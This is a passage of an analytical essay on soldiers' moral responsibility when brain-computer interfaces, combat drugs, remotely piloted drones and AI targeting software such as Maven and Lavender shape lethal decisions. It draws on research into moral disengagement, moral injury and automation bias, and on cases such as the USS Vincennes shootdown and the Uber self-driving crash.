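A brain-computer interface detects brain activity and turns it into instructions for a machine. According to *Wounds and Vulnerabilities*, one interface has enabled a tetraplegic man to walk and another has let a healthy person control several drones by thought. The technology is still at the clinical stage, but the US, Chinese and Russian militaries are interested in it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on non-surgical interfaces that could control drones.

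Suppose an operator has learned to launch a drone's missile by imagining that he clenches his right hand. He does this on purpose, so the strike is as much his own act as if he had pressed a button. Now suppose that, to save time, engineers make the weapon respond to the burst of brain activity that occurs when he spots something that looks like a target. He sees a man carrying a long object, which he would have recognised as a spade half a second later. His brain's reaction launches the missile, although he never decided to kill the man.

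A weapon could also respond to signs that its operator is about to act. In the 1980s, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet found that brain activity builds up several hundred milliseconds before a simple movement and starts before people report an intention to move. Researchers still argue about what this activity is. Libet thought that people could cancel the movement after they became aware of the intention. A weapon that fired as soon as the activity began would leave its operator no chance to do so.

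Criminal law generally punishes people only for voluntary acts. The Model Penal Code, on which many American states have drawn, defines an act as a bodily movement. It treats a movement as involuntary if it is a reflex or is otherwise not a product of the person's "effort or determination". The operator who imagines clenching his hand has not moved, so on a literal reading he could kill someone without acting. Courts could fix this by treating a deliberate mental command as an act. The death of the man with the spade presents a deeper problem, because it resulted from neither a movement nor a determination. If anyone is to blame, it must be for something earlier, such as putting on the headset while knowing that it might fire too soon, or designing it that way.

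International law could excuse a soldier who had lost control of his mind or body. According to a research paper from the British think tank Chatham House, a drug would exclude his criminal responsibility if it destroyed his capacity to control his behaviour and he had not taken it voluntarily. "Destroyed" is a high threshold, and a pilot who was only jumpy would not meet it. Brain stimulation or a powered exoskeleton might even let somebody else control a soldier's actions, according to the paper.

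Interfaces that also change brain activity would be harder to judge. Bioethics Today's *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* compares them to autocorrect, which sometimes changes what we meant before we notice. Such a device could filter what a soldier attends to and narrow his options while he still felt in control, so we could not rely on his word that a decision was his own. People under orders in the Belgian obedience experiments seemed to have the opposite problem, feeling less control than they had. The soldier's consent to wearing the device would also be weaker than usual, because he might not be able to tell what it was doing to him at any moment.

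Armies could avoid much of the authorship problem by limiting the interface to pointing out possible targets and requiring a separate, deliberate action to fire. But firing would then take longer, and such a weapon is meant mainly to save time.

### A verdict on each technology

| Technology | Use so far | What it affects | Does it damage the capacity for moral choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pervitin | The German army issued it in the Second World War | Stamina, and perception in heavy users | Probably yes, for a time, in soldiers who take it for days |
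| Captagon | Islamic State fighters took it | Stamina, mood and fear of death | Unproven, and indifference to one's own death is not enough |
| Dextroamphetamine | The US Air Force issued it to pilots | Wakefulness, perhaps also perception and patience | Possible, but Tarnak Farm does not show it |
| Propranolol | An ordinary medicine that researchers tested against trauma | Emotional responses and memories | No good evidence of damage, though it may weaken later remorse |
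| Brain stimulation | Trials, some of them with Navy SEALs | Attention, memory and appetite for risk | Results too mixed to say whether it helps or harms |
| Interface that obeys deliberate commands | Demonstrations | How a soldier carries out a choice | No |
| Interface that fires before a decision | Hypothetical | The opportunity to choose | No, but it takes the choice away |
| Interface that alters brain activity | Mostly speculation | Attention and deliberation | It could, and the soldier might not notice |

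## Does killing from a distance weaken the operator's moral judgement?

Drugs and brain devices act on the soldier himself. A remotely piloted aircraft, or drone, changes only where he sits and how he sees the people he may kill. In 2010 Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est, two Dutch researchers on the ethics of technology, argued that this can be enough to excuse him. It is tempting to think that somebody can always answer for a drone strike, because a human being decides to fire. Royakkers and van Est replied that this person, whom they call a "cubicle warrior", may be in no condition to answer for it. Their argument has six steps:

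1. The operator fights in safety, through an interface that resembles a video game.
2. This conditions him to dehumanise the enemy.
3. Dehumanising people leads to moral disengagement, so he does not feel the guilt that would normally hold him back.
4. A morally disengaged operator does not fully grasp that the shapes on his screen are people, or what his missile does to them.
5. It is reasonable to hold someone responsible for an act only if he is fully aware of its consequences.
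6. It is therefore not reasonable to hold the operator responsible.

The third step relies on the psychologist Albert Bandura. He thought that most people avoid cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it, and that moral disengagement switches this self-censure off. He described eight ways of doing so, which fall into four groups:

- A person can make the act look better by giving it a worthy purpose, using a milder name for it, or comparing it with something worse.
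- He can place the responsibility on whoever gave the order, or spread it over a large group.
- He can ignore or play down the harm.
- He can regard the victims as less than human, or blame them for what happened to them.

Royakkers and van Est concentrate on dehumanisation, but spreading responsibility across many people seems at least as likely to weaken the operator's moral judgement. *Not so remote drone warfare* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2021) reports that the US Air Force needs 210 people to keep a group of four Reaper drones working around the clock. A pilot could easily tell himself that the analysts and lawyers had made the real decision.

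Royakkers and van Est expected three developments to weaken operators' moral judgement further. Watching people die is stressful, so engineers might show operators abstract images instead. At the extreme, an operator might think he was playing a game while he killed real people. Software that advises or vetoes a strike could let him feel that the machine had made the moral decision. Faster operations would force him to act at once on a summary of the battlefield that he could not check. He would then monitor the weapon more than control it, and research suggests that people who feel they have little control go along more readily with unethical decisions.

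### Does the screen dehumanise the enemy?

Many soldiers besides drone operators fight through an interface. A fighter pilot may follow his target on a cockpit display, and an infantryman with a night sight may see a man as a green blob. To show that drone operators dehumanise the enemy, we need evidence about drone operators.

Royakkers and van Est quote two men. One, a young drone pilot, compared the work to a video game and said it could get "a little bloodthirsty". The other said that killing people was like squashing an ant, and that afterwards you went to get some pizza. This second man was Steven Green, an infantryman, though Royakkers and van Est present him as a cubicle warrior too. The reporter Andrew Tilghman heard him make the remark at a base south of Baghdad, while describing a man he had shot at a traffic checkpoint (Tilghman, in *Soldier’s words haunting now*). About three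 weeks later, Green took part in raping a 14-year-old Iraqi girl and murdering her and her family. After his conviction, he said in a statement that killing was intrinsically evil (Common Dreams (2009)). His remark to Tilghman is evidence that a soldier can become indifferent to people he kills at close range.

The other evidence they cite comes from general psychology. In one study, people who scored higher on moral disengagement were more likely to support military attacks on Iraq and Yugoslavia. In another, such people were more likely to want the perpetrators of the 11 September 2001 attacks killed. These results link disengagement to opinions about violence, but they don't show that a screen causes disengagement.

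Royakkers and van Est also rely on Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer who argued that killing becomes easier as the distance to the victim grows. Jeangène Vilmer objects that the worst atrocities of recent decades happened at close range, many of them with machetes in Rwanda. Grossman could accept this and still say that distance makes killing easier for most people.

A better objection is that a person can see someone well from far away. A British bomber veteran of the Second World War said that "the distance and blindness" had made his work possible. Drone crews are also distant, but they may watch a man for weeks and see him do his laundry and play with his dog. After they kill him, they have to zoom in and count the bodies, whereas a fighter pilot drops his bomb and flies home. Lee, who studies the crews of British Reaper drones, calls this a distance paradox, because the crews are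 on another continent but feel as close to their targets as airmen did in the First World War.

### Not caring and not knowing

Even if an operator dehumanises the people on his screen, he may still understand what he is doing. In Bandura's theory, people who morally disengage suppress the self-censure they would otherwise feel for an act, so they must have some idea that the act is harmful. An operator who believed he was playing a game would have no self-censure to suppress. A disengaged operator knows that his missile kills people and has stopped minding, which is usually a reason to blame him more.

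Royakkers and van Est also ask for too much knowledge when they require full awareness of the consequences, since no rifleman knows whether the man he shoots has children. Their own account says that the knowledge condition covers what people can reasonably be expected to know, and any trained operator can be expected to know what a missile does.

An operator may also be to blame for not knowing something, like the artillery officer who did not read the corrected map. A French image operator told Jeangène Vilmer that when the pictures are too hard to bear, "we zoom out to protect ourselves". This is sensible once a strike is over, but a crew that zoomed out before the strike and missed a child would be to blame for not knowing the child was there.

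In February 2010, a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles through the Afghan province of Uruzgan and mistook the passengers for Taliban. Analysts in Florida watching the same video reported seeing children, but the crew doubted this and played it down. American helicopters then attacked the convoy and killed as many as 23 civilians. The general who investigated called the crew's reporting inaccurate and unprofessional. The blurred video partly excuses the crew, but the analysts had given them a reason to look again.

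The argument succeeds in the extreme case that Royakkers and van Est imagine, where commanders trick an operator into thinking he is playing a game. The commanders would then be to blame for the deaths, and the operator would not. Abstract images are also a serious worry because they could hide facts an operator needs. But these objections apply to a particular display, and engineers can design one that shows him more.

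### What operators do and say

Joseph Campo, a US Air Force officer, interviewed 111 members of Predator and Reaper crews from 13 squadrons, all of whom had killed people by drone. None of them thought the work was comparable to a video game (Jevglevskaja and Galliott, *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, 2019). Campo also found 22 cases in which crews had permission to fire but held fire because they thought the situation didn't call for a strike or that too many others might be hurt (C4ISRNET, *RPA crews react emotionally to combat, study finds*, 2015).

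Lee recorded a similar case. As friendly troops approached, an armed man came out of a compound from which the Taliban had been shooting for days. The Reaper pilot had every approval he needed to fire, but he thought the man was probably a farmer in the wrong place. He refused, even though the controller on the ground scolded him over the radio for putting the troops in danger.

These refusals are better evidence of moral judgement than anything operators say about their feelings. The pilot noticed a reason to hold his fire and acted on it under heavy pressure, which is what moral autonomy requires. But we can't infer from 22 cases how often crews fired when they should have refused. Campo was also an officer interviewing serving airmen, who had good reason to present themselves as serious professionals.

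Some operators sound disengaged. Jevglevskaja and Galliott quote one who had aimed at a truck, killed its driver as well, and called it "two for the price of one". An experienced pilot who trained 19-year-old recruits worried that they might not feel the gravity of the work because they had grown up with shooting games. Jevglevskaja and Galliott conclude that the few published accounts support both popular images of the drone operator, the traumatised hero and the trigger-happy gamer, so we should not generalise from either.

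Private diaries may be more candid than interviews. Madeleine Rauch and Shahzad Ansari studied diaries that 43 people in the US Air Force's drone programme had kept without being asked to by researchers. Cambridge Judge Business School's *‘Cubicle’ warriors* (2021) summarises the results. One diarist thought that the people he watched could have been living in the rural Midwest if they had worn different clothes. Others came to know one flashy local woman so well that they nicknamed her Kim Kardashian and flew over on quiet nights to follow her love life. Although this was not very respectful, they clearly saw her as a person.

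Rauch and Ansari found four ways of coping with mixed feelings about the work. Some diarists held on to a soldier's duty to protect others, some told themselves that drones were a force for good, some accepted unpleasant things as part of the job, and the other 14 left. Nobody denied responsibility to feel better, which counts against Royakkers and van Est. But Bandura would recognise calling drones "a force for good" as a way of giving an act a worthy purpose. This belief might be moral disengagement or it might be true, and we can't tell which without knowing whether the strikes were justified.

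The diaries also suggest a problem with studying only people who still do the job. If those most troubled by killing leave, the crews who stay will on average be less troubled by it, even if the work hasn't changed anyone.

France sends its drone crews to an air base near the fighting, which was in Niger when Jeangène Vilmer interviewed them in 2020, and puts four people in the cockpit instead of two. The squadron's commander said that if one of them slips into "videogame mode", another will remind him that he is looking at women and children. The crews also talk to local people and learn about family life there, which helps them tell suspicious from ordinary behaviour. A former fighter pilot felt more responsible in a drone crew than he had in his jet. Other people used to choose his targets, but now his crew finds a person, decides whether he is an enemy, kills him and inspects the result.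 Jeangène Vilmer does not say how many people he interviewed, and French drones had been armed for only about seven months at the time.

### Does guilt prove that the operator understood?

Moral injury is lasting distress from doing, allowing or witnessing what violates one's moral beliefs. Brandon Bryant, who operated the camera on American drones from 2007 to 2011, used the term to describe his own condition. Enemark's *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* cites Bryant as evidence against the idea that operators are as detached as gamers. A man who feels guilty about a killing must see it as something he did, so he is not detached from it in the way Royakkers and van Est describe.

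The surveys show that some crew members suffer, though most of the surveys measure psychiatric symptoms, not guilt. Enemark reports a survey of 1,084 US Air Force operators in which 4.3 per cent had symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 10 to 18 per cent of personnel returning from deployment. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2019) puts the figure at 6.15 per cent. The review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* cites a study in which 8.2 per cent of US Army drone operators developed the disorder within 24 months. This last figure counts new cases, so we can't compare it directly with the others.

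Most of the research has been on Americans. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, gave questionnaires to 41 Israeli operators, 78 per cent of whom had seen battlefield scenes on their screens. The operators' average scores for depression and anxiety were well below the level for a diagnosis. Phillips, Sherwood and colleagues (2019), in *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators*, surveyed British crews and mentioned concerns about long hours, the blurred boundary between military and civilian life, and what operators see.

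Working conditions are a serious rival explanation for the distress, and distress caused by erratic shifts is not evidence of an operator's conscience. In an earlier survey of more than 800 American crew members, 46 per cent of Predator and Reaper pilots reported high stress, but they more often blamed long and erratic schedules than combat (Air & Space Forces Magazine). Chappelle and colleagues found that people who worked more than 50 hours a week were more likely to have symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder.

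But Chappelle and colleagues also found that symptoms were more likely in people involved in more events that killed bystanders. When Air Force researchers interviewed 74 crew members, those who had seen civilian casualties were about 1.9 times as likely to report negative reactions. The increase was almost the same for those who had seen unintended damage to property, so some of the distress may be about having made a mistake rather than guilt over harming civilians.

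The most direct evidence comes from Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026), who surveyed about 380 people in the drone force for *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*. They separated moral injury into distress at one's own acts, distress at what one had witnessed, and a sense of betrayal. Moral injury was most strongly linked to events that involved non-combatants or made people feel responsible. This makes it very hard to believe that operators in general see only shapes on a screen. But the link was especially strong for distress at what people had witnessed, which they could feel without thinking they had done anything wrong themselves.

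Guilt also comes too late to prove that an operator judged well. One of Campo's interviewees was elated after his first strike and became sad only the next day. He may have understood what he was doing when he fired, or adrenaline may have kept him from thinking about it until later. Conversely, an operator who kills a man about to attack a village may feel no guilt because he was right to do it. To find out whether distance affects moral judgement, researchers would have to compare the decisions that drone crews and other soldiers make in similar situations.

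### First-person-view drones

Nearly all of this research is about large drones whose crews work far from the fighting. In Ukraine, both armies now rely heavily on first-person-view drones, small aircraft that soldiers steer through video goggles and usually load with explosives and crash into the target. These operators often work within 20 kilometres of the front, and the enemy hunts them with drones and artillery.

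Tine Molendijk, a Dutch professor who studies soldiers' moral dilemmas, considers killing by drone intimate. In a 2026 Radboud University interview, *Even with AI-controlled weapons and unmanned drones, warfare remains human work*, she contrasts it with a typical firefight in Afghanistan, where soldiers saw flames in the mountains but not the people they were killing. A drone operator wearing goggles can follow a man so closely that the operator is practically standing next to him. She says that the first exploratory studies of moral injury in drone operators have had mixed results, and that operators may find it easier to stand behind a precise strike that hurts no innocent people.

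The operator of a first-person-view drone is close to the target in a different way from a Reaper crew. The drone's battery lasts minutes, so the operator may see a man's face without knowing anything about his life. If the drone explodes on impact, its video also cuts out then, though a second drone often films the result.

Molendijk adds that drone operators can't tell themselves "it was him or me". This is true of a crew in Nevada, but less true of an operator near the front, whom the enemy is trying to find and kill. Operators near the front are exposed to the fear and anger that remote crews largely escape, and these can be worse for moral judgement than working through a screen. In a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, fewer than half said that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Those who were angry or had lost comrades were more likely to admit mistreating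 civilians. A crew in no danger can wait, so commanders can hold it to stricter rules about when to fire.

Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Ukrainian drone crew was attacking a Russian soldier in a trench when he gestured for mercy. The crew stopped, dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and led him to Ukrainian lines, where he surrendered. In May 2025, a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity by using drones to attack civilians in Kherson province. The operators carried out these attacks even though they could follow the victims on live video.

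The Ukrainian crew's decision to spare the soldier shows that physical distance does not always destroy the ability to recognise a reason not to kill. Nor is a clear view enough to make people act on such reasons, as the attacks on civilians in Kherson show. Distance can hide people from an operator or give him time to look at them properly, and it can dull his sympathy or calm his fear. These effects may make a good decision harder or easier, but they rarely leave him unable to make one.

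## What happens to human judgement when software recommends the target?

An operator using a decision-support system may receive its conclusion about a man before looking at him, whereas a drone crew that follows a man for weeks forms its own opinion of him.

Suppose an army is looking for the people who plant bombs along a road. Its software combines drone video, phone records and old intelligence reports, and finds that one phone was close to three of the explosions. The program links the phone to a man in a nearby town. He drives the bus along that road, but the program lists him as a suspected bomber with a score of 87 and marks the house where he is now. An analyst has to approve or reject him as a target.

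The analyst may have no way to discover this. He sees a name, a score and a map, but not the records behind them, and even the program's makers may not understand how it works. He then has an excuse under the knowledge condition, though a weak one if he could have asked a colleague what the man did for a living.

The score may also mislead him. A score of 87 per cent may mean only that the man's movements resemble those of known bombers more closely than most people's do, not that there is an 87 per cent chance he is a bomber. Even a program that rarely makes mistakes can be wrong about most of the people it flags. In a region with 10,000 men, of whom 100 are fighters, a program that flags 90 of the fighters and only 1 per cent of everyone else will flag 99 innocent men, more than half of its list.

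An analyst has thirty more names to review and two minutes for each. Approving a name takes one click, while rejecting it requires a written explanation to his commander. If he rejects a man who plants a bomb the next day, everyone will know who let the man go, but if he mistakenly approves a bus driver, he can defend the decision by pointing to the software's score.

The hidden records and the software's score distort the information the operator judges by, while the deadline and the consequences of disagreeing discourage him from judging for himself. None of these damages his capacity for moral choice, as a drug might.

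### Automation bias and the moral buffer

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation against other evidence or one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two kinds of error that result from it. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as the analyst does if he approves the bus driver as a target. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. The analyst would make this error if he overlooked children at the house because the program had not marked them.

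In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor the instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had an automated aid that pointed out problems. When the aid missed a problem, these students noticed it only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without the aid. The instruments were accurate, so the students with the aid could have found the problems by checking them.

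More reliable software can increase automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Somebody who has checked 200 correct recommendations has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, but it may wrongly identify the bus driver as a target.

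In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet in two accidents, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to errors in the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, and partly to an established practice of relying on the automatic settings.

Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who studies how people work with automation, argued in 2004 that an interface can become a "moral buffer", which distances people from the consequences of a decision and lets them feel that the computer made it. They then feel less answerable for whatever advice they accept. This can happen without automation bias, which makes people more likely to accept bad advice. An analyst could check every record, correctly approve a real bomber as a target, and still feel that the software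 had killed him.

### What went wrong on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis combat system, which combined radar and other signals into a single picture, had recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. One operator had also associated it with a military code, probably because his equipment was still set to pick up signals from the airport. Someone announced an Iranian F-14 fighter, and the crew interpreted later information to fit that identification. The captain had 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning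 of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role.

Writers have drawn opposite lessons from this case. P. W. Singer, in *Wired for War* (2009), presents the crew as trusting the computer too much. Kahn and colleagues use it to illustrate algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good automated advice, and write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner. Neither account fits the inquiry's findings well. Aegis recorded the correct height and code, but the crew had to work out what the aircraft was, and they misidentified it mostly because they believed one another.

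The crew of the USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, are evidence of how an early label can affect people under pressure. After they heard the airliner called an F-14, they misread even accurate numbers. A label from a computer could have the same effect. The mistake was harder to catch because the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. The inquiry recommended looking into adding it.

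### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how easily a machine can change people's minds about killing in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They put volunteers in charge of a simulated armed drone, showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, and asked them to take the task seriously.

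In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each. Four were marked with a tick, for enemies, and four with a tilde, for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but not that it disagreed in half of the rounds regardless of whether the participant was right.

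The first experiment had 135 students and the second had 423 Americans who took part online. When the robot disagreed, the students changed their answers 58.3 per cent of the time and the online participants 67.3 per cent. The students' first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. For the online participants, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance.

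It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. A talking machine was only slightly more persuasive than one that displayed its answers as text. The students' initial confidence mattered more. Those who stuck to their answers had rated it at 66 out of 100 on average, while those who gave in had rated it at 49. Giving in did not make the students any more confident, which means many of them changed their answers while still doubting that the robot was right.

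These results do not show that people trust machines more than colleagues, because nobody in either experiment received advice from a human. Participants were barely more confident in their answers than if they had been guessing, so they had some reason to listen to a robot they believed was competent, and they never learned how badly it was doing. The task also tested memory for symbols, whereas an operator trying to work out whether a man with a spade is a farmer needs a different kind of judgement.

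Horowitz and Kahn compared advice from machines with advice from people. They asked 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile by their shape. After five practice rounds, each person had ten rounds, each with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, participants then received advice, which might be right or wrong, and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in testing.

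People changed their answers most often when the advice came from a well-trained human analyst, but when the adviser was still in testing, they were more willing to follow the algorithm than the human. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers in 20 per cent of rounds with AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. They conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much.

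The conclusion is plausible, but these percentages include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, which is a sensible use of advice. The statistical model was also very poor at predicting who would change an answer, so an army should not expect to prevent mistakes just by choosing operators who know about computers.

### Are soldiers any different?

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answer to match wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. If we count only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, and adjust for differences such as age and skill at the task, the estimates are about 8 and 18 per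 cent.

The cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested than to whether it was a human or a machine, which is roughly what we would want from an officer. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, but about as often for a human as for a machine.

Both groups apparently rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this probably overstates their distrust. The study counted 1,592 civilian rounds, and there should have been only about 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice in total. The figure therefore seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right.

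Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better results, but do not claim to have proved it. The civilians, however, came from nine countries and had taken part three years earlier. The cadets had also got 77 per cent of their answers right during practice, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. Adjusting for skill may not capture everything that distinguishes people who get into West Point.

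We also can't infer much about an officer in the sixth hour of a night shift from cadets who spent a few minutes looking at aircraft shapes. Experienced professionals can be very susceptible to automation bias. In 2023, the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Accuracy fell even in the most experienced group, from 82 per cent when the suggested rating was right to 46 per cent when it was wrong.

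The setting can change moral choices too. Christen, Narvaez and colleagues (2021), in *Trolley dilemma in the sky*, had US Air Force cadets and civilian students operate a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. Participants were less willing to sacrifice one person to save five when that person had a higher social value, especially on military missions. People may therefore follow advice about whom to kill to a different extent than advice about wing shapes.

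Software may have little influence when soldiers can see clearly. In 2024, researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra ran shoot-or-don't-shoot experiments with and without software that interprets images. Their report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, indicates that the software had no clear effect in simple situations where people felt confident in what they saw. This result and the low confidence of the students who gave in to the robot suggest that advice matters most when people cannot tell what they are looking at, and unfortunately those are largely the cases armies want the software for.

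### Moral advice and the feeling of responsibility

The aircraft task has a right answer that anyone can check, but a decision to attack when civilians are nearby may not. The psychologist Adriana Salatino has studied such decisions with colleagues including Emilie Caspar, who ran the experiments on obedience and the sense of agency. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (2024), Salatino, Prevel and Caspar proposed a way to test how autonomous systems affect both moral decisions and the sense of agency.

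In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk to others. In separate parts of the experiment, they worked without AI support, with an aggressive AI, and with a conservative AI. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they said they felt less responsible with either AI than without one.

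This study is the closest thing to a direct test of Cummings's moral buffer, and it supports her idea. The cadets also felt less responsible with the cautious system, so the buffer does not depend on the software encouraging violence. But an indirect measure of their sense of agency rose in the morally difficult cases. They may have been fully aware of acting while thinking that someone or something else shared the responsibility.

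As with people who obey orders, feeling less responsible does not make a cadet less responsible, but it may lead him to take less care next time.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, followed 62 cadets over three months as they worked through ethical problems with a robot or a human adviser. The cadets wrote down their own judgement before hearing the advice, and about half then moved towards the advice, whether it came from the robot or the human. Yet many cadets advised by the robot said they did not trust its morals. One objected that a computer program "only sees the end goal". Cadets who agreed with the robot gave their own reasons, for example that fewer people would die.

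The cadets may have changed their minds because a good argument persuaded them, or they may have followed the advice first and found reasons for it later. It is hard to tell from the study which happened, and the difference matters because only a cadet who was persuaded has judged by moral reasons.

### Targeting software in current wars

We know much more about which armies use this software than about how their operators treat its recommendations.

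The United States uses the Maven Smart System, which combines information from many sensors and helps identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. They also cite a Bloomberg report that American forces relied on Maven in the 2026 war against Iran, where it got information to senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days. NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version for its own command. Ukraine has several systems, including Delta and Kropyva, that collect battlefield data and recommend actions.

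People usually make the comparison with Iraq to boast about efficiency. It also shows that far fewer people look at each target, and some of the 2,000 might have known about the bus.

Israel's army has publicly described a system called Gospel, which recommends targets for analysts to examine. Much more of what we know about another system, Lavender, is disputed. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers whom he did not name. They alleged that:

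- Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants
- a check of a sample had found it to be wrong about 10 per cent of the time
- for junior suspects, officers often did little more than confirm that the target was a man, and one said he spent about 20 seconds on each
- early in the war, the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant

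If the first two allegations are true, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The officer who spoke of 20 seconds said he added only a stamp of approval.

The army replied that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said such tools only help analysts, who must independently verify that each target is lawful. It said it assesses the expected civilian harm for each target, and denied carrying out strikes when this harm would be excessive.

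Kahn and colleagues think the claim that checks took seconds was probably wrong, and cite a later Washington Post investigation. They think the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. But both accounts could be partly true, since commanders who accept less certainty can also accept quicker checks. If they did, they were responsible for that choice, and automation bias would not explain it.

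It is confirmed that Israel uses software to help find targets and that its rules require human approval, but the public record does not show how carefully officers reviewed targets before approving them. An army could provide useful evidence by publishing how often its analysts reject a recommendation, and why.

### Software that blocks the shot

Software can also forbid an attack. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots, which he described in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

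Before the robot fires, the governor compares the planned attack with prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It permits the attack only if the attack breaks none of these prohibitions and the robot's orders require it. The governor then estimates the likely harm to civilians and looks for a weapon and an aiming point that would keep this harm proportionate. If it finds none, it blocks the shot. A human can override the block, but only by explicitly accepting responsibility.

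An army could put a similar governor on a weapon that a soldier controls. It would interfere with his moral choice less than a recommendation does, because a recommendation gives him a reason to kill a particular person and perhaps a reason to stop thinking about it. With the governor, he still has to find his own reason to fire. Like the rifle that locks when its sensor detects a child, it only prevents him from carrying out certain wrong decisions.

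But a soldier who knows about the governor might assume that he may fire whenever it doesn't intervene. He would then commit an error of omission if he fired at a clinic that the software had failed to recognise. A shot can also be legal and still be wrong. A governor would probably have let the British Reaper pilot shoot the man he took for a farmer. The governor is therefore most useful as a check after the soldier has decided, and he should have to decide as if it did not exist.

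### Who takes the blame?

When an automated system fails, the nearest person often gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that operators with little control over a system absorb the blame for its failures, and so protect the system and its makers.

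Armies often blame civilian deaths on "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make decisions. Devitt (2022), who works on the ethics of military AI, adds "cooked apples", good soldiers whose superiors put them in a system that nudges or coerces them into following an algorithm. Other people may then unfairly blame these soldiers for the result, or the soldiers may blame themselves and suffer moral injury.

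Her main example is civilian. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software kept changing its classification of her and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The year before, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The remaining operator was looking at her phone. Her job was to watch a car that rarely made mistakes, and research since the 1940s has shown that people are bad at this kind of monitoring.

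Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable and later charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was the only person to face criminal punishment, but Devitt's statement that a judge held her solely liable is inaccurate.

She was still partly to blame, because she could have put down the phone. Her employer shares the blame because it had made it harder, though not impossible, for her to pay attention. If she had been watching the road and still had only 0.2 seconds to react, she would have been fully a moral crumple zone.

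The same test applies to the analyst. If he had time to ask about the bus driver and did not bother, he is to blame. If his commander gave him 20 seconds and no access to the records, we can infer little about his judgement from his approval, and most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the procedure. In practice, operators are not always blamed; the US Navy disciplined nobody for shooting down Flight 655.

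### Can software help people judge better?

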